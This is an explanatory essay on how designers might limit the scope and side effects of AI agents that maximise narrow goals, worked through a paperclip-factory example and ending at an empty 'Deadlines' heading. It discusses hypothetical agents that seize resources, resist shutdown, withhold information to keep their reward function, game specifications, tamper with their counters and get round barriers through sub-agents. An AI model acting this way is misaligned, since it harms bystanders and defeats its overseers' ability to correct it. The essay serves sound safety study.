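# Limiting the impact and scope of AI agents that maximise a narrow objective

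## What it means to maximise a narrow objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that books flights and edits files for someone. The agent's objective is the rule that scores the results it might bring about. Many objectives are narrow, meaning they score one or a few features of the world and give no score to the rest. For more than twenty years, AI safety researchers have studied what happens when a capable agent maximises such an objective, and how the agent's designer, or whoever assigns the task, might limit its reach and effects.

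The standard example is a paperclip factory. Suppose that the owner of a small works puts an agent in charge of production and scores it by the number of paperclips made in a month. The agent can order wire, run the machines and draw power and water. It compares three plans (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Possible results | Expected paperclips | Outside the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machines on the usual wire | 10 million for certain | 10.0 million | Little changes |
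| Buy up the district's wire and run all night | 14 million (90%), or 6 million after a breakdown (10%) | 13.2 million | A fence maker runs out of wire |
| Do the same and add machines cooled from the river | 18 million (80%), or 5 million after a breakdown (20%) | 15.4 million | The fence maker runs out of wire, and the river falls from three metres to one |

The third column is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Economists call the score an agent gives an outcome its utility, and the probability-weighted total the expected utility. For an action a with possible outcomes o, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o). In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a utility function as a real-valued weighting of how desirable different outcomes are. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky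 writes in *Paperclip maximizer* that when a paperclip maximiser has evaluated any two actions, it prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips. It need not foresee everything or consider every possible plan.

The agent at the works therefore chooses the third plan. It does not use the last column of the table, so it would rank the plans the same way even if the river dried up.

A low river is a side effect, a change that the agent causes but its task does not require. Using up wire is not a side effect, because making paperclips requires it. The owner could protect the river with a constraint, which is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet rather than a quantity that the agent tries to increase. If the river may not fall below two metres, the agent rejects the third plan, however many paperclips it would produce, and chooses the second. The fence maker still gets no wire,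 because the constraint covers only the river.

An agent's scope is how much of the world it may act on to achieve its goal, for how long, and by what means. The owner probably has in mind her own building, her usual suppliers and the working day, but the objective includes none of these limits.

### Where the paperclips come from

The paperclip example entered the academic literature with *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The paper is about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first uses paperclips to show that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence's sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later returns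 to the example to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a bad mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom generalised the first of these points. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, we cannot assume that a sufficiently clever machine would see that paperclips are not worth the loss of a river. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and a footnote adds that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install.

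The AI factory manager first appeared in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. An AI designed to run a factory is given the final goal of maximising paperclip production, and it converts the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. The book calls this "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, defines the term as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure in pursuit of some goal, at people's expense.

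In a mailing list post in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, Yudkowsky mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips. The two may well have thought of the example separately. Yudkowsky has since said that he intended a different lesson. According to GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a community encyclopaedia entry, he had in mind an AI whose designers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes converged on one that looks arbitrary to any human. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, and they call it an outer alignment failure when the designers themselves specify the wrong goal. The difference affects what a limit can do. Better wording of the goal would help the owner of the works if her wording was at fault, but much less if the agent had picked up a goal that nobody wrote.

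### Why a narrow goal can have wide effects

An argument about resources links "paperclip" to the river, the district's wire and outer space, none of which the word itself implies. Omohundro set out this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and restated it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

If an agent ranks plans by their expected score, anything that makes a better plan possible is useful to it. Space, time, matter, free energy and computing power are useful in this way for almost any goal, whether it is making paperclips, proving theorems or winning at chess. Provided that holding more of these resources does not lower its score, they cannot make the agent's best plan worse, because the agent can leave them unused. They have positive value to the agent whenever its best plan needs them.

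Taking a resource usually leaves someone else worse off, but the agent considers that loss only as far as it affects its own goal. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power and money would help it win, and it could get them by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Its utility function doesn't include the harm to the bank, so that harm doesn't affect its decision. The robot does have a reason to prevent being switched off, because it would then win no games. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that the system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

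Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He notes that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These aims include acquiring resources, self-preservation and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The reasoning applies even when the goal looks local. A superintelligence that valued only what happens on its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to build computers that plan the planet's affairs better, and to build stronger defences around it.

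How far the reasoning applies depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom allows that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or without the technology to turn them into something useful, may often do better to leave them alone. For example, an agent that can only order wire by telephone will not take apart the district. An agent that competes with others of similar power may also do better to leave resources alone. There are separate disputes about whether the argument applies to a goal with a fixed target, such as one million paperclips, and about how general the argument is.

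It is also unclear whether real systems would behave as maximisers. Omohundro argues in his talk that self-improving systems would move towards doing so, since an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and drives in circles for ever. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that expects to meet nobody who will exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. The maximiser is better treated as a limiting case that shows what an objective favours when an agent pursues it as fully as possible.

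### A region to which the agent is indifferent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions. Each region i has a state sᵢ, and at each step the agent acts in every region. It holds a stock of resources, which it shares out among the regions. The resources in a region determine which actions are open to it there, and actions can use up resources or yield new ones. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions in their final state:

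U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, which means that no change in the region alters the score. The paperclip agent is indifferent to the river valley in this sense.

In the model, an agent that is indifferent to the valley will still take resources from it under a mild condition. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without drawing anything from the valley. Suppose the valley contains what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and returns whatever the agent puts in, as solar panels return the energy used to make them. Suppose too that these resources make possible a plan elsewhere that scores more than u. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the valley, because a plan that takes nothing from it scores at most u plus the valley's constant, while the plan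 that uses it scores more than u plus the same constant.

An agent that gives the valley a little weight may still sacrifice it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the result to an agent whose score for the region can vary by at most Δ. If using the region would gain the agent more than Δ elsewhere, every optimal plan still draws on it. Their model doesn't include chance, so applying it to the works means treating the expected figures as certain. The best plan yields 13.2 million paperclips without the river and 15.4 million with it, a gain of 2.2 million. If the owner rewrites the objective so that the state of the river can shift the score by at most the equivalent of one million paperclips, the agent still drains the river. If the limit is three million, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

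Giving a region a large weight causes a different problem, which the paper illustrates with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s worth flipping elsewhere, the agent burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Either way, someone who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it. To leave a region as it was, an agent needs an objective that favours its original state, which is a more specific requirement than placing a high value on the region.

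The model also implies that a powerful agent would take our energy and matter if the gain exceeded the resources spent taking them, even if there were far more elsewhere. This counts against the common reassurance that such an agent would leave ours alone because it could find so much elsewhere. Another common reassurance is that the agent would benefit from trade and cooperation, which holds in the model as long as they bring in more than the agent could get by force.

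Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. Their agent can compute without limit to find the best plan, is not part of the world it acts on, and faces regions that affect one another only through its stock of resources. They also acknowledge that their theorems describe what the best plan contains but don't show whether a particular program with limited computing power would find it.

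### Five places for a limit

Their paper gives two ways to avoid the problem: not building powerful agents that maximise, or choosing a goal that gives the agent the right incentives towards the places where people live. A finer division is more useful for restraining an actual agent, and the literature offers five places where the owner could put a limit.

The owner can change the goal, asking for the quantity her customers have ordered by the end of the month instead of as many paperclips as possible. Or she can keep the goal and change the decision rule, which the agent uses to choose a plan based on scores, so that it accepts the first plan it finds that is expected to yield nine million paperclips. She can limit a plan's effects, for instance through an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score the more it changes the world outside its task. She can also limit resources by capping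 the wire, electricity, money or computing time the agent may use, or by lowering its score as it uses more of them. Finally, she can limit which suppliers, accounts, machines and hours the agent is authorised to use. A plan that needs the river is then ruled out because she never gave permission for it, regardless of its effect on the river or the price of the water.

It matters whether such a limit is part of how the agent chooses or is imposed from outside. In his talk, Omohundro is pessimistic about external barriers, arguing that a capable system will treat a barrier as one more problem to solve if getting past it would serve the system's goal. He is hardly more hopeful about a built-in aversion that covers only what the agent does itself, since the agent could build a second agent to do the forbidden thing. On this view, the owner's two-metre rule has to apply to any contractor the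 agent hires to pump the water, as well as to the agent's own pumps.

The sections below first discuss why designers tend to state a constraint exactly but leave the scope of the goal open, then examine the five places in turn.

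## Why designers fix constraints exactly and leave the scope of goals open

Suppose the owner of the paperclip works tells her agent to make as many paperclips as possible, each from 1 g of wire that is 1.00 mm thick, give or take 0.02 mm. Anyone can check by measurement whether a clip meets this specification, but no measurement could show that the works had made too many, because the goal sets no upper limit. People who write instructions for machines or contractors often seem to state the constraints exactly and leave the scope of the goal open in this way. If this pattern is real, its causes determine what someone would have to add to such instructions before giving them to a maximiser.

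### Goals and constraints in design theory

*Design Exploration Assessment Methodology* (Clevenger, Haymaker and Ehrich, 2010) defines terms for comparing how designers search for a good design. A goal states the properties a design should have. A constraint limits the options a designer may choose, such as the types of window, while a requirement limits the results, such as the cost of heating. *The Methodological Unboundedness of Limited Discovery Processes* (Cassel, 2014) takes its definitions from a later version of this framework. In Cassel's definitions, each goal has a target value, and a departure from the target counts against the design. Constraints are limits on the properties of the solution. A design that meets all the constraints is feasible, and the feasible design that does best on the goals is optimal.

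The rule about the wire is a constraint under either definition. "As many paperclips as possible" isn't quite a goal in Cassel's sense, because it has no target the agent could overshoot. If the owner had asked for ten million, making twelve million would depart from that target. So goals don't have to be open-ended, and if they usually are, it is because people habitually write them that way.

The habit does little harm in ordinary design work, because a maximiser is safe if every option it can choose is safe. In an experiment by Clevenger and colleagues, professional designers tried to make two office buildings more energy-efficient, one a renovation in Phoenix and the other a new building in Burlington, Vermont. Their objective was to maximise net present value, calculated as a baseline budget minus the cost of the work and thirty years of discounted energy bills. The goal had no upper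 limit, but the designers could choose from only two or three options for each of eight features. This gave 576 possible designs for the renovation and 864 for the new building, none of which involved taking the neighbour's land.

### A cap that nobody wrote

The agent at the works doesn't have a fixed list. Suppose that on its first morning it can run the machines but can't order anything, and that the store holds 50 kg of wire. It can then make 50,000 clips at most. Later the owner allows it to place orders:

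| Wire the agent can use | Amount | Most clips it can make |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the store | 50 kg | 50,000 |
| The usual month's deliveries | 10 tonnes | 10 million |
| All the wire in the district | 14 tonnes | 14 million |

The specification is the same in every row. The cap of 50,000 came from the amount of wire in the storeroom, so it disappeared when the agent could get wire elsewhere.

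The rule about thickness still works at 14 million clips because it applies to each clip separately. A maximiser would order the thinnest wire the rule allows. Wire 0.98 mm thick weighs about 4% less than the same length at 1.00 mm, so the agent would get about 2,000 more clips out of the 50 kg. It would not go down to 0.97 mm if the owner counts only clips that meet the specification.

An exact measure doesn't help if it leaves out something the designer took for granted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is easy to measure precisely, so the agent turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. They point out that the specification was too broad and should also have required the red block's top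 face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They suggest that designers more often overlook such assumptions than decide to rely on them.

### Why the scope goes unstated

One explanation is that a constraint on a product is easy to test. An inspector can reject a single paperclip without knowing anything else about the factory, but judging whether the agent has gone too far requires knowing everything its plan affects.

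Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, develop this point by comparing an AI system's reward function with a contract. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. A complete contingent contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that such contracts are usually impossible to write. The parties fail to imagine some circumstances, and others cost too much to think through and draft. A term is also useless if it depends on facts that a court could not verify. A court could easily verify the thickness of wire, for example, but not whether the fence maker needed the wire more than the works did.

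Rewarding the measurable parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on agents who have several tasks, only some of which can be measured. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will do more test preparation and teach less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes weaken the reward for the measurable task. For example, a self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for courtesy to other drivers can have an effect.

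Reducing the reward wouldn't help the factory owner on its own. If she halves the score for every paperclip, the agent ranks its plans in the same order as before. A teacher on a fixed salary has other reasons to teach well, but the agent's objective contains only paperclips. A smaller reward can change the agent's choices only if the objective includes something else to weigh against paperclips.

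A second explanation is that the scope of a task normally has limits that nobody needs to write down. A human manager has a budget, is subject to the law and can only do a limited amount in a day. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the social part of this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. Courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

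Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the problem will need similar support from outside the reward function. They don't think designers should build one community's norms into the machine, because the right answer varies too much. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. The system would have to work out what the people around it regard as part of the agreement. They propose this as research and don't present a system that can do it.

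The third explanation is that people find out what they want while they are doing the work. Cassel observes that the most important step in a design is often recognising a goal or constraint that nobody had specified. Parties to a contract may also deliberately leave a term open, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or because a court can settle the matter later with better information. An agent that buys the district's wire in one afternoon leaves the owner no time to reconsider. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a more advanced agent that expects people to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep the one it has.

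### Counterexamples

People often fix a quantity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. A customer who pays a builder by the hour may set a ceiling on the bill. The two office buildings in the energy experiment each had three storeys and 100,000 square feet of floor, and the designers could not change either figure.

These cases fit the explanations above better than they fit a general rule about goals. Pounds of peas and hours of work are easy to count. The customer who pays by the hour also has a reason to set a ceiling, because the builder could otherwise keep adding to the bill. The owner of the works has never needed to tell her managers not to buy up the district's wire, because none of them had the money or the time to do it.

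There are also counterexamples among constraints, many of which people leave vague. Drivers must obey an exact speed limit, but they also have a loosely defined duty to accommodate others on the road. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a request to fetch coffee includes an implicit request to avoid harming anyone in the break room. Few people would think of stating this constraint, let alone defining it precisely.

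So designers only roughly follow the pattern of fixing constraints exactly and leaving goals open. It is more accurate to say that people state exactly what they can measure and expect to argue about or pay for, and rely on their surroundings to settle the rest. The rest includes much of a goal's scope and some of the most important constraints. A handful of examples and a body of economic theory support this view, but a count of real specifications would test it better.

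Fixing the quantity in the pea contract also leaves much unsettled. The contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, and it doesn't prevent the supplier from stripping a neighbour's field to fill the order.

### Cassel's proposal

If nobody can list everything that matters in advance, an agent could be built to treat its list as incomplete. Cassel suggests this in an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. He starts from the paperclip maximiser and describes the danger as a program that doesn't treat its current resources as appropriate limits. He doubts that the usual response, specifying goals more carefully, can produce a set of goals without a loophole when a machine pursues them single-mindedly.

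He proposes treating the goals a designer gives an agent as suitable only for the situation they were stated for, which includes particular resources, operations, expected consequences and stakeholders (the people with an interest in the outcome). If the agent finds a new means, it has to look for further goals that the new means might affect before using it. In the wire example, "as many as possible" was a reasonable instruction for an agent with 50 kg of wire in the store. Once the agent can order wire, it should find out who else uses wire and what they need it for before ordering any.

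Cassel sees two ways this could go wrong. The agent might do nothing, either because the goals it finds contradict one another or because it won't act while there might be goals it hasn't found. Or it might search for goals the way a paperclip maximiser makes paperclips, and use up the world's resources looking for more.

Cassel bases his answer on how designers work. They begin with enquiries that take little effort among many stakeholders, switch quickly between possible solutions and their likely effects, and check their expectations with prototypes and trial runs. They stop a little after new ideas become scarce. Cassel connects this to a branch of statistics in which the number of categories isn't known beforehand. A newcomer who asks residents to name the best restaurant in town hears a new name almost every time at first, and later hears mostly repeats. The rate at which new names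 appear helps her estimate how many she hasn't heard. An agent could use the same method to estimate how many interests it has overlooked.

Cassel's paper gives the stopping rule. Let v be the size of the improvement that some undiscovered goal would lead to, p(v) the chance that further enquiry would reveal it, and c(v) the cost of the enquiry. The agent can stop when p(v) × v < c(v) for every v. (The comparison is a special case of the value of computation, which a later section covers.)

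Suppose each round of questions around the district costs $200. At first the agent has a 50% chance of discovering an interest worth $5,000, so a round is worth $2,500 on average and the agent should ask. After several rounds the chance has fallen to 3%, so another round is worth only $150 on average and the agent stops.

The rule prevents the endless wait for a complete list, but it needs another assumption, because one can always imagine an undiscovered goal of enormous importance. Even a 0.1% chance of finding an interest worth $1 million makes another round worth $1,000, so the search goes on. Cassel therefore assumes a maximum for how much any one choice can matter by any one criterion. The result depends heavily on that maximum. If the designer sets it at $5,000 and the river is worth $1 million to the people who live beside it, the agent may stop asking before it learns about the river.

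The second worry is harder to answer. The rule counts the downsides of searching, which would stop an agent from searching for ever as long as the rule counts all of them. But the search might harm something the agent hasn't discovered yet. For instance, the agent could run its search on computers cooled with water from the river. Cassel suggests that agents can gather information through small or reversible experiments. This would reduce the danger, although the agent would still have to judge which experiments are reversible.

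The agent also needs a way to measure v. An agent that measures everything in paperclips will place no value on the fence maker's needs, so it will have no reason to ask about them. In Cassel's framework, the value of a discovery depends on stakeholders' preferences, so the agent has to care about those preferences before it knows what they are. It also has to decide how much weight to give each person. Cassel acknowledges that stakeholders don't all have equally legitimate influence and that they may refuse to settle their conflicts, which leaves his worry about contradictory goals largely unanswered. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this is a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

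Cassel therefore describes a different kind of agent, not a rule that the owner could add to her paperclip maximiser. He presents the essay as a set of uninformed thoughts on superintelligence, and neither the essay nor the paper includes a working agent.

### When optimisation ruins what the objective omits

An incomplete list of goals can cause serious damage, though it doesn't always. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives mathematical conditions under which the damage becomes arbitrarily large.

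In their model, a state of the world consists of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and a person cares about all of them. Her utility U(s) is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also increases with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a lowest possible value bᵢ. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

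Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled. At the works, the river runs dry if paperclip production can always use a little more water.

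That might still be an acceptable result if the paperclips were worth more than the river. The second theorem gives a condition under which the result is certain to be unacceptable. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u is compact. This means roughly that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any u and any proxy that leaves out an attribute, the robot eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is no such general guarantee.

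Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a kind of world that meets the condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from slightly more of it, divided by the resources this uses up: (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). The sets are compact if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, U and C are each a sum of separate terms (one for each attribute), and increasing any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Falling sensitivity is fairly common. The owner values her ten-millionth paperclip less than her first, and the district values the last of the river more than the first few centimetres it loses.

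As an illustration, they model a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only the first two in the proxy. Utility rises at first, then falls. They also tried every other pair of attributes, and each eventually led to a loss of utility.

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is wrong in two ways. His main example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, which can't go below zero. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25,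 because beauty can't fall below zero. The compactness condition holds in both cases. If the floor were −10, the agent would finish with a total of about −5.7. The theorem therefore shows that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low, but not whether they are low.

The other objection is that the condition excludes too much. It can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet Neth shows the same kind of failure with a utility function that has such a limit. He also notes that the result about omitted attributes describes where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there. These are good reasons not to treat the second theorem as a forecast. Neither objection affects the first theorem, which is more useful to the owner because she can use it to consider how low the river could go and how much that would matter.

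### Remedies

Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. An objective can include every attribute people care about and increase with each one, but still exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some exchange rates, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. If the feasible set is bounded and contains a bad state in which no attribute could increase without another decreasing, then some objective of this kind leads to that state. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, and say they can't tell how likely training is to produce one.

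Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the omitted attributes fixed instead. If the agent may not change the river or the fence maker's supply, only the things in its objective can vary, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The proof takes one line, but the requirement is hard to meet because there are many omitted attributes and most of them are unknown. Researchers working on impact penalties try to achieve something similar by restricting changes to the world as a whole.

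Their other remedy is to update the objective regularly. At fixed intervals the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately, since in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. So they assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, any gain in the proxy is a real gain as long as the world stays close to where it started. The person has to update the proxy before the world changes too much, so the robot must change things slowly compared with the time people take to react, and it must not interfere with the updates.

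Each remedy guarantees an improvement, but not the best outcome. To guarantee that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine them. At each step, the proxy contains only the two attributes to which the person's utility is most and least sensitive, and the robot holds all the others fixed. It trades one for the other until the person chooses a new pair. This process converges on the best possible state for her if utility is concave and the resource constraint convex, which roughly means that each further gain in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources. The method demands a lot of the person, who has to know at every step which attributes matter most and least, even though she couldn't list them all at the beginning.

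A designer who can't keep revising an agent's objective can instead limit what the agent is able to do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes and never change. In its model, the designer writes the objective without knowing what the environment will make possible, and the agent then chooses its policy with full knowledge of the environment. The paper gives conditions under which almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Catastrophe here means performance below a threshold set between the result of an uninformed policy and the much worse result of optimising an arbitrary goal. Writing an objective that avoids this would take an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences.

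Under the same conditions an incompetent agent is safe. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the company is no worse off, and if it acts at random, it is unlikely to get a change to the code accepted. They also prove that the right limit on capability can prevent catastrophe while still letting the agent produce valuable results. At the works, the storeroom happened to limit the agent in this way. The agent could make 50,000 useful paperclips from the 50 kg of wire there, but it had no means of reaching the fence maker's supply.

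## Goals with a fixed target or a deadline

A storeroom holding 50 kg of wire limits the agent only until it can order more. The owner could instead put the limit in the goal, by asking for a set number of paperclips. The agent scores 1 if it reaches the target by the end of the month and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is its probability of success. For the three plans the agent compared at the start, the probabilities are:

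| Target for the month | Usual wire | District's wire | District's wire and river cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 10 million | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| At least 12 million | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| At least 15 million | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

When the agent's goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, it drained the river. With a target of 10 million, it chooses the usual wire because the more ambitious plans might fail. A target can therefore remove the reason for a drastic plan, but only if the factory can reach it by ordinary means. If the owner asks for 15 million, only the river plan can succeed, so the agent drains the river.

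With a target of one million, all three plans score 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the river, even though this target looks the safest. In practice no plan is certain to work, and the agent would choose river cooling if it made success even slightly more likely.

### Why the agent might never stop

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that tiny differences of this kind could lead an agent with a modest target to take over any amount of resources. His example is an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12* summarises a version with only ten. The argument has four premises:

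1. The agent's score depends only on whether the paperclips exist.
2. The agent is never completely certain that they do. Its counter may be faulty, or its memory of making them may be false.
3. It can always do something to make success a little more likely, such as counting again or building better instruments.
4. It always chooses the option with the highest expected score.

If all four are true, continuing always has a higher expected score than stopping. This leads to over-verification, in which the agent keeps checking a finished task and uses more and more material and energy to become surer that it is finished.

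Suppose the agent has filled the warehouse and is 0.999 sure that it has a million paperclips. A recount doesn't add any paperclips, but it lets the agent find a shortage and make the missing ones. The chance of a shortage is 0.001. If a recount detects nine out of ten shortages, and the agent then fixes them, its probability of success rises by 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, to 0.9999.

If recounts are free, the agent makes this one. The next is worth 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009, and since the gain never reaches zero, the agent never stops. If each recount costs 0.001 on the same scale, the agent doesn't make even the first one, because the cost is more than the gain. (A later section discusses how a designer could set such a price.)

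However many recounts the agent makes, they can't be worth more than 0.001 in total, because there was only a 0.001 chance that it had missed its target. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such ceiling, since another million are worth as much to it as the first million. This difference matters if the agent also cares about something else. The agent that maximised output would have spared the river only if the penalty for draining it were greater than the value of 2.2 million paperclips. An agent that is 99.9% sure it has met its target would spare the river if the penalty were 0.002, or one five-hundredth of the value of success.

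Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the premise that nothing else affects the score. People can't be certain that they have locked the front door either, but they stop checking because they have other things to do, which an agent with one goal and free resources does not. A fixed target is safer than an open-ended one if the agent has even a slight reason not to continue, but that reason has to come from something other than the target.

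### Exact numbers, minimums and ranges

The wording of the target affects how much there is to check. Suppose the counting machine's errors have a standard deviation of 1,000, so its total is usually within about 2,000 of the true number.

If the owner asks for at least one million, the agent can use 10 kg of wire to make 10,000 extra in case the count is wrong. When the machine reads 1,010,000, the margin is ten standard deviations, and the chance that ordinary counting error hides a shortage is less than one in a billion trillion.

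Asking for exactly one million rules out overshooting, because 1,000,001 is as much a failure as 999,999. When the machine reads one million, the chance that the true number is the same is only about 1 in 2,500. The agent therefore gains a lot from better counting, so an exact target makes over-verification worse. A range from 990,000 to 1,010,000 works better. The agent can aim for the middle, with an equally large margin on each side and no reason to exceed the upper limit.

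None of these wordings accounts for the possibility that the machine is broken or the agent's memory is false. If the agent falsely remembers making the first million paperclips, its memory of making the extra 10,000 may be false too.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested requiring the agent to be only 89% to 95% certain. If success means being at least 95% certain, an agent that is 99.9% certain has nothing to gain from another recount. But this goal is about the agent's own beliefs, so the agent might reach it by tampering with the counter. The commenter also noted that Bostrom considers similar suggestions and still thinks constraining the agent would be extremely difficult. Another option is to put the threshold in the decision rule, which makes the agent a satisficer, the subject of the next section.

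### As soon as possible

If the owner wants something quickly, gathering extra resources may only waste time, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Convergence?* He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to become more intelligent, invent new technology or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk.

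Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. He thinks Bostrom is too quick to infer that something is rational to pursue from the fact that it would be useful. A planet-sized computer would help an agent check its paperclips, but whether the agent should build one depends on the resources required, the risks and the alternatives.

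The instrumental convergence thesis is about what most agents are likely to do, and the milk example isn't meant to refute it. Gallow tests the thesis by assuming that Sia's desires are random and asking which choices they would favour. He finds that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. Over-verification is an extreme way of leaving less to chance, so the argument about recounts is compatible with his findings.

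The milk example works because the errand is short. Preparation can't save more time than the job would take without it, so if the trip takes ten minutes, Sia gains nothing by preparing for longer than that. Preparation can save time on a larger job. At its usual rate of 10 million a month, the works needs about three days to make a million paperclips. If the agent first spends a day obtaining machines that triple its output, it finishes in two. For a job of this size, "as soon as possible" gives the agent a reason to take equipment from the rest of the district.

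Sia could also over-verify after leaving the milk on the doorstep, because it can't be certain that it delivered the milk or that it really was milk. Checking can't delay a delivery that has already succeeded, and if the delivery failed, a late one is still better than none. Since checking might help and can't make the result worse, an agent with no other concerns would keep checking.

### Deadlines

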